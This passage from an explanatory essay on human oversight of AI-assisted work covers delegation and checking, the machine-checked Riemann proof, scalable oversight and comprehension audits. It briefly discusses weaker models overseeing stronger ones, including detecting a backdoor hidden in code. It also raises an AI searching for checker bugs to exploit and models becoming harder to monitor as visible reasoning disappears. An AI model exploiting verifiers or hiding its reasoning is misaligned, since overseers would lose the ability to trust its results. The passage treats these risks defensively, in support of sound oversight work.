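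Lin and colleagues describe two ways in which AI pushes people towards letting it replace their judgement. One is that a finished output removes the checkpoints along the way. A doctor who writes a report from scratch has to look at the lymph nodes before writing that they are normal. They have to measure a spot to give its size, and while measuring they may notice that its edge is ragged. An AI draft already contains both sentences, so the doctor can still look at the scan but no longer has to in order to complete the report. Lin and colleagues argue that people lose the steps at which they would normally state constraints, test unusual cases, justify trade-offs or ask about missing evidence.

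The other is that fluent text may lead people to stop checking once an answer sounds right, when they should go on until they have tested it. A junior colleague's confused paragraph prompts questions, but an AI draft can be equally smooth whether or not it describes the spot correctly.

Before an organisation adopts a tool, it can list the checks that people currently make as they work and see which of them the new workflow would still require. It can do this even without measurements of either effect.

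### Sudden collapse or gradual decline

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of declining steadily. Their figure, a sketch that isn't based on data, shows AI-assisted performance and human understanding diverging as people delegate more, with a dot at the point where the person can no longer recover from an anomaly. They argue that a working AI system makes up for the understanding people have lost, until something unusual happens and people suddenly have to say which assumption failed but can't.

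This is a good argument that organisations will discover the loss suddenly, but the loss may have been gradual and gone unnoticed until someone needed the lost ability.

Lin and colleagues add that small losses of understanding can build up into disproportionate losses of safety. Simple arithmetic supports this claim, even without assuming any collapse. Suppose a doctor has to rebuild a case in ten steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and one failure spoils the result. The chance of success is the chance for a single step raised to the tenth power.

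| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.85 | 20% |
| 0.80 | 11% |

Small declines in a doctor's skill at each step add up to a large decline on the whole task. But the decline is smooth, and no row marks a point where oversight ends.

A fixed deadline can produce a true cliff, where a small slowdown turns reliable success into failure. Suppose a surgeon needs the answer within an hour and the doctor's ten steps take equal time. At 5.5 minutes a step, the doctor finishes in 55 minutes. At 6.5 minutes, the work takes 65 minutes and the answer comes too late to use. Real cases vary in length, which makes the drop less abrupt but still very steep. If the total time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five minutes, the doctor meets the deadline about 84% of the time at the faster pace and 16% at the slower one.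 Since Lin and colleagues define the threshold partly by what people can reconstruct under time pressure, cliffs like this are most likely in jobs where an overseer has to act quickly.

An organisation can also create a sharp line by setting a pass mark, as drink-driving laws do. A driver just over the legal limit commits an offence, although they are barely more dangerous than a driver just under it. In the earlier example, where a company's overseers had to catch 75% of serious errors, someone who caught 74% would fail, although they would let through only about one more error in every 5,000 changes than someone who caught 75%.

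If ability declines smoothly, an overseer just below the threshold is only slightly worse than one just above it, and some practice or a second reviewer may be enough. The organisation should also be able to explain why it set the threshold where it did. If ability drops sharply at the threshold, the organisation should keep its overseers well above it, because a bad night's sleep could be enough to take someone below it.

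The experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis cannot settle whether people's performance more often falls gradually or all at once. Their critical boundary separates two kinds of machine, and rankings do not show how abruptly performance fell. It is therefore safest to use "threshold" to mean a standard that someone has to set for each role, unless tests of that role reveal a sudden drop in performance.

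### A model of when people stop checking

People may also change their behaviour abruptly when their abilities have hardly changed. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model of one worker and one kind of task to show how this could happen.

The worker chooses how much of the work to delegate to an AI system and how hard to check the results. They know how accurate the AI is, and weigh the value of success against the cost of failure and their own effort. Harder checking catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. When the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand. The overall success rate is

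(1 − d) × w + d × [a + (1 − a) × c × w],

where d is the share of the work that the worker delegates, w is the worker's own success rate, a is the AI's success rate, and c is the chance that the worker catches an AI error. The worker never rejects a correct answer in this model. That flatters human checking, because real experts sometimes overrule an AI system that was right.

In the main illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Working by hand raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.10 × (8 + 6) = 1.4 points to the worker.

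A worker who is so poor at checking that it is never worth the effort will work by hand as long as that takes less than 1.4 points of effort. If they get out of practice and the effort rises from 1.35 to 1.45 points, they will delegate everything and check nothing, and the success rate will drop from 75% to 65%. The change is abrupt because every task in the model is alike, so if one is worth delegating, they all are.

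The same settings give different results for other small changes. Checking ability here runs from 0 to 1.

| Small change | What the worker does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Working by hand costs 1.45 points instead of 1.35, and checking isn't worthwhile | Switches from working by hand to delegating without checks | 75% to 65% |
| The AI's accuracy rises from 67% to 69%, working by hand costs 1 point, and checking isn't worthwhile | Switches from working by hand to delegating without checks | 75% to 69% |
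| Checking ability rises from 0.34 to 0.36, and working by hand costs 1 point | Switches from working by hand to delegating everything and checking hard | 75% to 74% |
| Checking ability falls from 0.20 to 0.18, and working by hand costs 2 points | Keeps delegating, with less than half the checking effort | 67% to 66% |

So small differences in checking ability can produce an abrupt change. In the third row, the worker unexpectedly starts to delegate because they have become better at checking. The worker gains because delegating saves effort, but the organisation loses slightly because it cares more about success than the worker does. Once checking ability passes about 0.39, the organisation gains too.

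The last row is closer to the passive approver. As their ability falls, people who already delegate put gradually less effort into checking, until they stop. Huang and colleagues describe an exception for work in which a light check catches almost nothing. A glance at a long contract may be no better than not reading it, so the worker either checks thoroughly or doesn't check, and a small loss of ability can make them stop checking altogether.

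In the second row, a better AI system makes the result worse. The AI has improved enough that the worker stops doing the task, but it is still less accurate than they were. A worker who only believes that the AI has improved will make the same switch, and the result will be worse still. Neither case requires laziness or automation bias. But in this model, delegating to an AI that is at least as accurate as the worker cannot lower the success rate, even if nobody checks anything.

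Some of the abruptness comes from the simplifying assumptions. When Huang and colleagues let tasks vary in difficulty, or gave the worker an increasing penalty for heavy delegation, the jumps became smoother. Some workers still delegated when doing so harmed the organisation.

The evidence from real work is slight. Huang and colleagues applied the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays, counting a reading as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician was right on 17 cases (44.7%) alone and 15 (39.5%) with AI, while the AI alone was right on 14 (36.8%). Chance could easily explain these differences. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of how to use the model, not as confirmation of their results.

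The model also assumes that people's ability to check AI work is fixed, so it cannot show whether delegation weakens that ability, as Lin and colleagues fear. But it does give managers a reason to look again at how people review AI work after each upgrade, because reviewers may have changed their habits even if they are as capable as before.

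## When checking a result can replace understanding how it was reached

In Huang and colleagues' model, people find AI errors through their own skill and effort. But sometimes, most clearly in mathematics, a machine can check a result so well that nobody needs to follow how the AI reached it. This is hard to reconcile with the threshold, which requires overseers to be able to reconstruct the reasoning behind the work they approve.

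### A proof that nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the spacing of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude, but he published no paper explaining it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that the real length was 60,000. Reading it at 20 pages a day would take more than eight years.

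Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained any comments, according to Jay's article for a Chinese technology outlet, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026). Yet a day later the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, declared "full confidence" in the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They had checked the proof without understanding it, and McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

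Their confidence came from a small program, the kernel, which has to accept every step of a Lean proof. Suppose a proof has shown that every prime greater than 2 is odd, and that 7 is a prime greater than 2. The next step concludes that 7 is odd. The kernel checks that the second fact meets the condition in the first, and that the conclusion is the first fact with 7 filled in. If the second fact said only that 7 is a prime, the kernel would reject the step. Because the kernel applies the same fixed rules to every step, checking a longer proof takes more time but doesn't require more insight.

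The kernel also removes the need to trust whoever wrote the proof. It checks the steps in the same way whether Claude had a brilliant idea or stumbled on the answer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes running all the files through Lean's kernel, then running a second, independently written checker on the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. Neither found an error. In a similar test by Sutherland (2026), reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the second checker took only about 28 minutes.

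### What people still had to understand

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a 2026 post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

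Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, written ζ, which takes complex numbers as inputs. In ordinary notation it reads:

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Someone had to know why the exceptions are there. The negative even numbers are zeros that mathematicians already understood, and the hypothesis does not cover them. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, so Mathlib assigns a value and the statement excludes that case. Someone also had to check the definition of ζ. If Mathlib had defined ζ as a function that always equals 1, it would have no zeros, and the "hypothesis" would be trivial to prove.

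Experts had examined the statement long before there was a proof. It appeared in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. After Alpöge's release, volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

For other results, it is harder to confirm that the checked code states the intended theorem. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that sorts the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, around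 38 came with code that never stated the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only that it had passed could easily have assumed so.

People also had to understand the checker well enough to know how it could fail. In July 2026, an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem, passed both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated copy of an independent checker called nanoda. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the failure to two unrelated programming errors, one in each checker.

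Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) uses this case to question the value of independent checkers, and says its author knew of no instance where one had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later de Moura, who created Lean, reported that an AI system had found other mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker does help, but the Collatz case is a good reason not to treat two approvals as proof.

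Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that its method cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the software used to build or run con-leche could still cause errors, so the developers also produced a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to have the same bug (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

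By Lin and colleagues' rule about the weakest capacity, the mathematicians who certified the proof might still fail as overseers, because they couldn't reconstruct the argument, though they could verify it and knew what their checks left out. Yet their approval was sound, and the rule can accommodate this if "reconstruction" means being able to justify accepting the work. They could explain why the statement was the right one, why the checkers deserved trust and which axioms the proof assumed.

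### What the shorter version changed

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a new version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long. Volunteers had tried to shrink the original by deleting unused code, but Jay reports that they could remove only about 8% and the result never compiled. Sernau's group rewrote the proof instead. The original took 21 hours to build on a powerful machine, while the new version takes one or two hours on an ordinary one if Mathlib is already in place.

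The theorems are identical, and all six kernels that Rubinstein used accepted the new proof. The rewrite changed little for anyone who wanted to know only whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. It mattered more to people who wanted to check the proof on their own computers or learn from it. Anthropic's researchers also released an edition with explanations and a reading guide. This edition is the easiest to read, and at about 300,000 lines it is about four times as long as the compact one.

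With help from several AI systems, Rubinstein drafted a readable 265-page account of the proof in the style of ordinary number theory, but it reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims without fully proving any of them. The Lean check doesn't show that such an account is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it may produce a valid proof that follows a different argument. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. A person can rely on Lean to approve the theorem, but also has to compare the two arguments before approving the paper.

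### Proofs too long to survey

Philosophers debated a similar case decades ago, the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to a long list of cases and having a computer check them, which took more than a thousand hours.

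In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a new kind of mathematics. Mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it and see that it works. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part, so people who accepted the theorem relied partly on evidence that the machine had run correctly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument.

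Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a brilliant colleague called Simon. At first the others can follow Simon's proofs, but later the proofs become too long, and Simon only reports that he has checked them. The community comes to accept "Simon says" as a legitimate step in an argument. Tymoczko asked how "the computer says" differs from this. He answered that people may have good grounds to trust the computer, but that those grounds come from engineering and physics rather than mathematics.

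Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying a proof is how people find out that it is one, not part of what makes it one. On his view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing what counts as a proof. People make mistakes when they survey long proofs by hand, too.

Teller seems right about what a proof is, but an overseer still has Tymoczko's practical problem of deciding whether the evidence is good enough. If Claude had merely announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, believing it would have meant accepting "Simon says". Lean lets people check Simon's steps without trusting him. Mathematicians have since formally checked the proof of the four-colour theorem, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists among the results with a full formal proof.

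Checking has even reassured a mathematician who understood the argument. Peter Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). A team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof in Lean without fully understanding it.

### When a check is enough

By itself, a successful check shows only that the checker accepted the work. An overseer can conclude that the work is good enough for its purpose only if the checker reliably rejects work that doesn't meet the specification, and the specification is correct and covers everything that matters.

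Suppose a specification would rule out a share s of the serious errors in some kind of work, and the checker catches a share k of the errors that the specification rules out. The share that escapes is

1 − s × k.

If s is 0.7, even a perfect checker lets 30% of the errors through. Improving the checker from 99% to 100% only reduces the share of errors that get through from 30.7% to 30%. An organisation in this position should spend its time on the specification.

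The checker and the specification must also be independent of the system that did the work. If two checkers each miss 1 error in 100 and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only 1 error in 10,000. If they share a blind spot, a second approval may add nothing. An organisation also cannot safely multiply the error rates when an AI searches for anything the checkers will accept, because the AI may find the rare case that both wrongly accept. Breitner (2026), who developed con-leche, calls this concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche*, and had seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. Even so, the volunteers who checked the Riemann proof worked from an inert export, which malicious code in the original files could not affect.

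The Riemann proof met all of these conditions unusually well. Most office work does not.

A software test suite often fails first on completeness. The tests in the payment example ran correctly, but they didn't include the provider's rule about where the key belongs. The mistake was a silent defect, an error that the available automatic checks do not reveal. Tests also cover only a sample of cases. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so a thousand tests leave almost all of them untried, whereas a formal proof can cover every one. The tests also aren't independent if the same AI writes both them and the code, since a misunderstanding about the provider could end up in both. Software can be checked more reliably when people can state exactly what it must do. Con-leche, for example, is a program that Claude wrote together with the proof that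 its method is sound.

In medicine, a reliable test of a diagnosis may not show whether the doctor made the right decision. If the doctor in the chest scan example follows the AI's advice and orders a biopsy, a laboratory can test the diagnosis reliably and independently by examining the tissue, but the result does not establish whether the biopsy should have been recommended. Even if the AI's estimate of an 80% chance of cancer is accurate, one in five such biopsies will find no cancer, and recommending them may still have been right. A complete specification of a good recommendation would have to include the patient's wishes, which the patient may not know until they have discussed them. A second AI could review the recommendation, but if it learned from the same records, it could repeat the same mistake.

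People may not even agree on the specification for a policy draft. Suppose a city asks an AI to design a rent subsidy of $2,400 a year for households that earn less than $30,000. A program can confirm that subsidizing 10,000 households would cost $24 million a year and that the draft cites the right laws. But a family whose income rises from $29,900 to $30,100 would gain $200 and lose $2,400. The program will flag this only if somebody has written it to check for sudden losses. Even then, council members might disagree about whether keeping the rule simple justifies the loss. The effects on rents would take years to appear, and nobody could observe what would have happened without the subsidy. If the AI also chose the criteria for judging its draft, the check wouldn't be independent.

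In each of these jobs, an overseer can leave some parts to a checker. A city official doesn't need to repeat the multiplication, and a doctor doesn't need to analyse the tissue. They still have to know which parts no checker covers, and understand those parts themselves.

### Asking AI to check AI

AI systems might help with those remaining parts. Researchers call this field scalable oversight. Its central problem is supervising systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task", according to a definition quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges. Its proponents hope that a bad argument is easier to spot when a capable opponent points out the flaw.

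Joshua Engels and colleagues tested such methods in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) by having weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games. They rated the models' abilities on a scale like the one used in chess, then estimated how often a chain of AI overseers would succeed against a system 400 points stronger. In chess, a player with that advantage would expect to score about 91%. The estimated success rate for oversight was about 52% in debate, but only about 10% when the overseer had to detect a backdoor hidden in code. The exact figures may not apply to current systems or real work, because the study used games and models that are now old. Still, the large difference between tasks is a reason not to assume that a method that works for one kind of review will work for another.

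Con-leche is a more encouraging example. Claude wrote the checker under close human supervision, and the community then used it on a proof that Claude had also helped to write. Although Claude worked on both, nobody had to trust Claude that con-leche's method was sound, because the official Lean kernel, which Claude did not write, had checked the proof of its soundness.

When an AI reviewer reads a policy draft or a large code change and reports no problems, it usually gives people no comparable way to check the result. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless", and say there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. They also expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers well before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. They cite an OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff now have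 little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced.

Their word "meaningless" is too strong for the Riemann proof, where people who did not understand the argument had excellent grounds to approve it. But it is fair to require those who want AI review to replace human understanding to show how many serious errors the reviewer misses in that kind of work, including errors that the reviewing model and the model under review are both prone to make. Until then, an AI reviewer can help an overseer find problems, but its finding none is weak evidence that there are none.

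### Whether written reasoning helps an overseer

Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an overseer who has no adequate way to check the result could try to follow those steps. As with Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, the overseer can test whether the steps support the answer but shouldn't rely on them as a record of how the model computed it.

Checking a result instead of how it was reached works best when the argument for the result is short and complete. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a chess program that sacrifices its queen and justifies the move by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. A good player can verify this without knowing how the program found it. He contrasts this example with a system that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide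 on a mortgage. A full account of how the system weighed them would be useless to most people, while an account of the two most important facts would leave out 98 others that might have changed the decision. He concludes that for some decisions no explanation can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. An overseer rarely needs full accuracy, but a loan officer who sees only the two facts could miss a bad reason among the other 98.

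Written reasoning may also become less available. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An overseer can still ask such a model to justify its answer afterwards, but loses a chance to see which alternatives it considered or which assumptions it left out of its final answer.

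This matters little for a theorem in Lean, because the kernel never used Claude's reasoning, but it matters much more for the biopsy and the rent subsidy. A doctor who used to notice a missing test result while reading the model's reasoning will have to know to look for it.

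## Testing what overseers understand without AI help

A hospital cannot tell from a doctor's approvals whether the doctor would notice that missing test result. If the AI is usually right, a doctor who understands the scans and one who doesn't will approve nearly all the same reports. To tell them apart, the hospital has to use an unaided check, in which it hides the AI's answer and asks each doctor to reason about a case. In Lin and colleagues' three-part template for designing such checks, an organisation states what people in a role must still understand, writes checks for it, and describes what would go wrong at work if they lost that understanding.

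The list of things to understand should be short and cover only what oversight depends on. The checks then test verification, reconstruction and boundary awareness. Lin and colleagues fill in the template for several fields, including these two:

| | Software engineering | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| What people must still understand | Assumptions, invariants and ways of failing; the intent and trade-offs behind the design | How to form a differential diagnosis; the physiology behind it; how to spot contradictions; when to escalate |
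| Unaided checks | Walk through the invariants; diagnose a planted bug; give reasons for an extension before coding it; trace the cause of a past incident | Work through a case without an AI summary; review a chart with planted errors; list the possible diagnoses; decide whether to escalate on incomplete evidence |
| Signs of failure | Engineers hand debugging back to the AI; hidden faults go unnoticed; the design drifts until the system is hard to maintain or recover | Doctors defer to the AI when an alert should stop them; their vigilance declines; they don't contest bad advice when time is short |

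These entries are only a starting point. An examiner who uses "Walk through the invariants" still has to decide which invariants matter and how good an answer has to be.

### A test for one role

Suppose the company in the payment example wants to test the engineers who approve AI-written changes to its payout service. After reading its incident records and the provider's documentation, it decides that each of them must be able to explain:

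- how a lost reply could make the service pay someone twice
- what the provider needs in order to recognise a retry
- what tests against a mock can and cannot establish
- which changes must wait for a test against the provider's live system
- how to stop a rollout, and why resending failed payments can make things worse.

The company leaves out programming syntax, as Lin and colleagues would, and writes two questions for each of the three capacities.

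| Capacity | Question | Good answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | The AI reports that retries are safe because every test passes. What else would you check? | Whether the live provider pays only once when it receives the same request twice | More tests against the mock |
| Verification | This change creates a new key for every attempt. Is that a problem? | Yes. The provider will treat a retry as a new request and may pay twice | No. Unique keys are safer |
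| Reconstruction | The provider makes a payment, but its reply never arrives. What happens next? | The service resends the request with the same key, and the provider returns the first result instead of paying again | "The key prevents duplicates", without saying how |
| Reconstruction | A new provider forgets keys after 24 hours. What has to change? | The service must stop retrying before then, or first check whether the payment went through | Nothing, because requests still carry a key |
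| Boundary awareness | A change to the request format passes every test, but nobody can run the live test today. Do you approve it? | No. The release waits | Yes, because the tests passed |
| Boundary awareness | At 11.30 at night, payments fall by 90% without any errors. What do you do first? | Restore the old version, call for help, and resend nothing until it is clear which payments went through | Ask the agent to find and release a fix |

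An examiner gives two points for a complete answer, one for an answer that needed a prompt and none for a wrong one. To pass, an engineer needs at least three of the four points for each capacity. An engineer who scores 4, 1 and 4 therefore fails, even though one who scores 3, 3 and 3 passes with the same total. The company might also fail anyone whose answer would cause customers to be paid twice, whatever their other scores.

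A strict rule combined with a short test will fail some good people. A strong engineer might answer 80% of such questions completely, 15% after a prompt and 5% wrongly. If the answers are independent, this engineer's chance of reaching three points on one capacity is 0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.88. The chance of reaching three points on all three capacities is 0.88³, or about 68%, so the engineer fails about one time in three. Allowing a second attempt with new questions cuts the chance of failing to about one in ten. A second attempt helps weak engineers much less. Someone who answers 40% completely and 30% after a prompt has about a 6% chance of passing on one attempt and a 12% chance of passing at least once in two.

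Research on how programmers understand code suggests some forms the questions could take. Participants in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) answered four multiple-choice questions about each piece of code, covering what it did, how it would run, how it was structured and how to maintain it. They could still see the code but not the AI tool, and they had two to three minutes, so they couldn't put off reading the code until the quiz. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) suggests that teachers ask students to predict, before consulting an AI, which files a change should affect, or ask them to respond to a hypothetical new requirement, as in the question about the new provider.

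According to *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025), researchers also commonly ask people to rate how confident they are that they understand the code. An employer should not rely on these ratings, because the developer who shipped code in an unfamiliar language had been confident enough to approve every line.

The last part of the template describes signs of failure in daily work, between tests. In this role, an engineer might respond to an alarm by pasting it into the agent and be unable to name a suspected cause, or might repeatedly approve changes to the request format without a live test. If engineers who pass the test keep doing these things, the company should consider whether the test is at fault as well as the engineers.

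Lin and colleagues recommend that organisations test people before giving them formal responsibility for oversight, and repeat lighter checks periodically. Someone who fails may need practice or more time per review. If everyone in a role depends entirely on the AI's reasoning, the organisation may have to admit that the role provides no real oversight.

### Why the check has to be unaided

According to Lin and colleagues, organisations often mistakenly test people while they can see an AI explanation. An engineer who can ask the AI why a request carries a key will give a good answer whether or not they understand it themselves. The explanation may also repeat the error in the work. Experiments on skill loss remove the AI for much the same reason.

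Engineers will have AI tools at work, but the test should still cover the knowledge they need to judge the AI's work without its help. If they get that knowledge from the AI, they are trusting the thing they are supposed to check. Other skills can be left off the list if engineers have a reliable, separate tool for them. Accountants can rely on calculators, for example, because calculators are dependable and have no connection with the accounts under examination. Similarly, the company can leave arithmetic off the list if a separate, reliable program checks it.

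An unaided check can still allow some tools, and Lin and colleagues do not want to forbid them. The engineer can have the code, the logs and the provider's documentation, because the engineer still has to interpret this evidence. The examiner only has to remove tools that would interpret it for the engineer.

Testing engineers without AI help does not show how well they catch errors when they have it. An engineer who fails the test might still have caught the error with an AI's help, and one who passes might defer to the AI when it is available. A company that wants to know how many errors reach its customers also has to test people in their normal working conditions.

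### Comprehension audits

A fixed set of questions works well for a payment service whose rules change slowly, but less well for an AI company, whose researchers may approve work this month that did not exist last month. Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits for AI companies, and their procedure is the most detailed so far. Independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work. If those people cannot explain it, the company must pause further development of the work and any release that depends on it.

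The audit covers a "contribution", which could be an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change to how the company trains its models. A single contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results must answer for all of it, no matter how much the AI did.

The auditors need expert knowledge of the field, and they first learn the company's systems much as new staff would. They then follow its research and choose which contributions to audit within a fixed budget. They choose some for their importance or novelty, some because of signs of inattention, such as reviewers leaving fewer comments, and some at random. They prepare by reading the code, results and decision records, without telling the team. If they find good evidence of understanding or decide that the risk is low, they can drop the audit and file a report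 explaining why, unless the audit was chosen at random.

The team hears about the audit only when the auditors schedule a meeting. Bodkin and colleagues don't specify how many days' notice to give, but the notice should be too short for people to make up for poor understanding. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the auditors record the result as "Unable to Assess", and the work is on hold until the meeting takes place.

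The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. The contributors may use an AI assistant to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or compose an answer. They must say when an answer draws on something they learned after finishing the work.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the value of follow-up questions with a fictional case, which they wrote with Claude's help. A team has built a system that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The automatic tests have passed, and a person has reviewed every change. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a training run that stops early, and the leader says the system excludes it. When the auditor asks to see this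 in the code, a colleague finds that the system instead replaces the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped early could therefore outrank finished runs on tests it never took. Nobody in the meeting knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

### How much the team has to know

Bodkin and colleagues set three levels of required understanding. The team has to justify its own work but doesn't have to retrace the model's computation, which fits the more sensible reading of "reconstruct".

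| Level | What it covers | What contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, and the process the team followed | A thorough grasp, including the reasons for important decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | Good knowledge of the results and evidence of appropriate care |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field in general understands |

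The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. Any critical gap means failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for fixing lesser problems. Auditors can also give one when a colleague has left and the team has lost what that person knew. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the people who take over about two months to regain that knowledge.

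The grades measure understanding, so a team can pass despite poor judgement. In a second fictional case, an engineer sees a strange result on one test, reruns it and reports only the normal second result. When asked to justify leaving out the first, the engineer admits, "I can't." Bodkin and colleagues still pass the team, with recommendations, because the engineer knew about the anomaly, could list its possible causes and recognised the weakness when questioned. They want to measure lost understanding clearly without giving people a reason to hide mistakes.

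That is a reasonable choice for an audit of understanding, but a pass doesn't establish that someone is above the threshold. Lin and colleagues describe verification as including finding unsupported steps. This engineer saw the unsupported step only after an auditor pointed to it, and no auditor will be there for most decisions.

Contributors can ask for corrections to the draft report and then appeal to a review board. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new meeting would give the team more time to prepare. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

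After a failure, the pause covers internal use as well as public release, and a senior executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem. The pause ends when the auditors confirm that the team now understands the work. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, the company suspends the unit's authority to release anything and withdraws the affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues say the company must not discipline individuals for failing, because people who fear for their jobs will conceal what they don't know.

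### When a team shares the understanding

For each important aspect of a contribution, Bodkin and colleagues require at least one responsible person who can answer questions about it. They do not require any one person to understand the whole contribution, which they consider unrealistic in research that many people do together.

Three colleagues are much more likely to understand all of a contribution between them than one person is alone. Suppose the contribution has ten important aspects, and each colleague has a 70% chance of understanding any one of them. If these chances are independent, one person understands all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. At least one of the three understands a given aspect with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%, so they cover all ten between them with probability 0.973¹⁰, or about 76%.

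The team's knowledge is useful only if it informs the decision. When one of these colleagues approves a change alone at night, there is still a 30% chance that they don't understand the aspect that matters. A faulty change could also go out because two engineers haven't told each other what they know. One may know that the payment provider accepts the key only in the body of the request, while the other knows that the mock never checks where the key is. Each could answer every question about their own part and still miss the fault.

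Auditors can look for shared understanding by asking how the parts depend on each other and who spoke to whom before the approval. Written reasons for past decisions also help. Lin and colleagues warn that teams lose their shared understanding when they stop recording these reasons and defer to the AI's output. A company that relies on shared understanding should require the right people to talk before an important approval, or test the approver individually.

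### How many audits are enough

An AI company cannot audit every contribution, so it has to rely on a sample. Suppose a share p of its contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors choose contributions at random. Each audited contribution then passes with probability 1 − p. If the results are independent, n audited contributions all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

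If the company wants that chance to be at least d, it needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − d.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − d). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 25% and a 99% chance of finding a failure, the formula gives −4.6052 / −0.2877 ≈ 16.01, so the company needs 17 audits. For a failure rate of 5% and a 90% chance, it gives −2.3026 / −0.0513 ≈ 44.9, so the company needs 45. The same formula gives the rest of Bodkin and colleagues' table.

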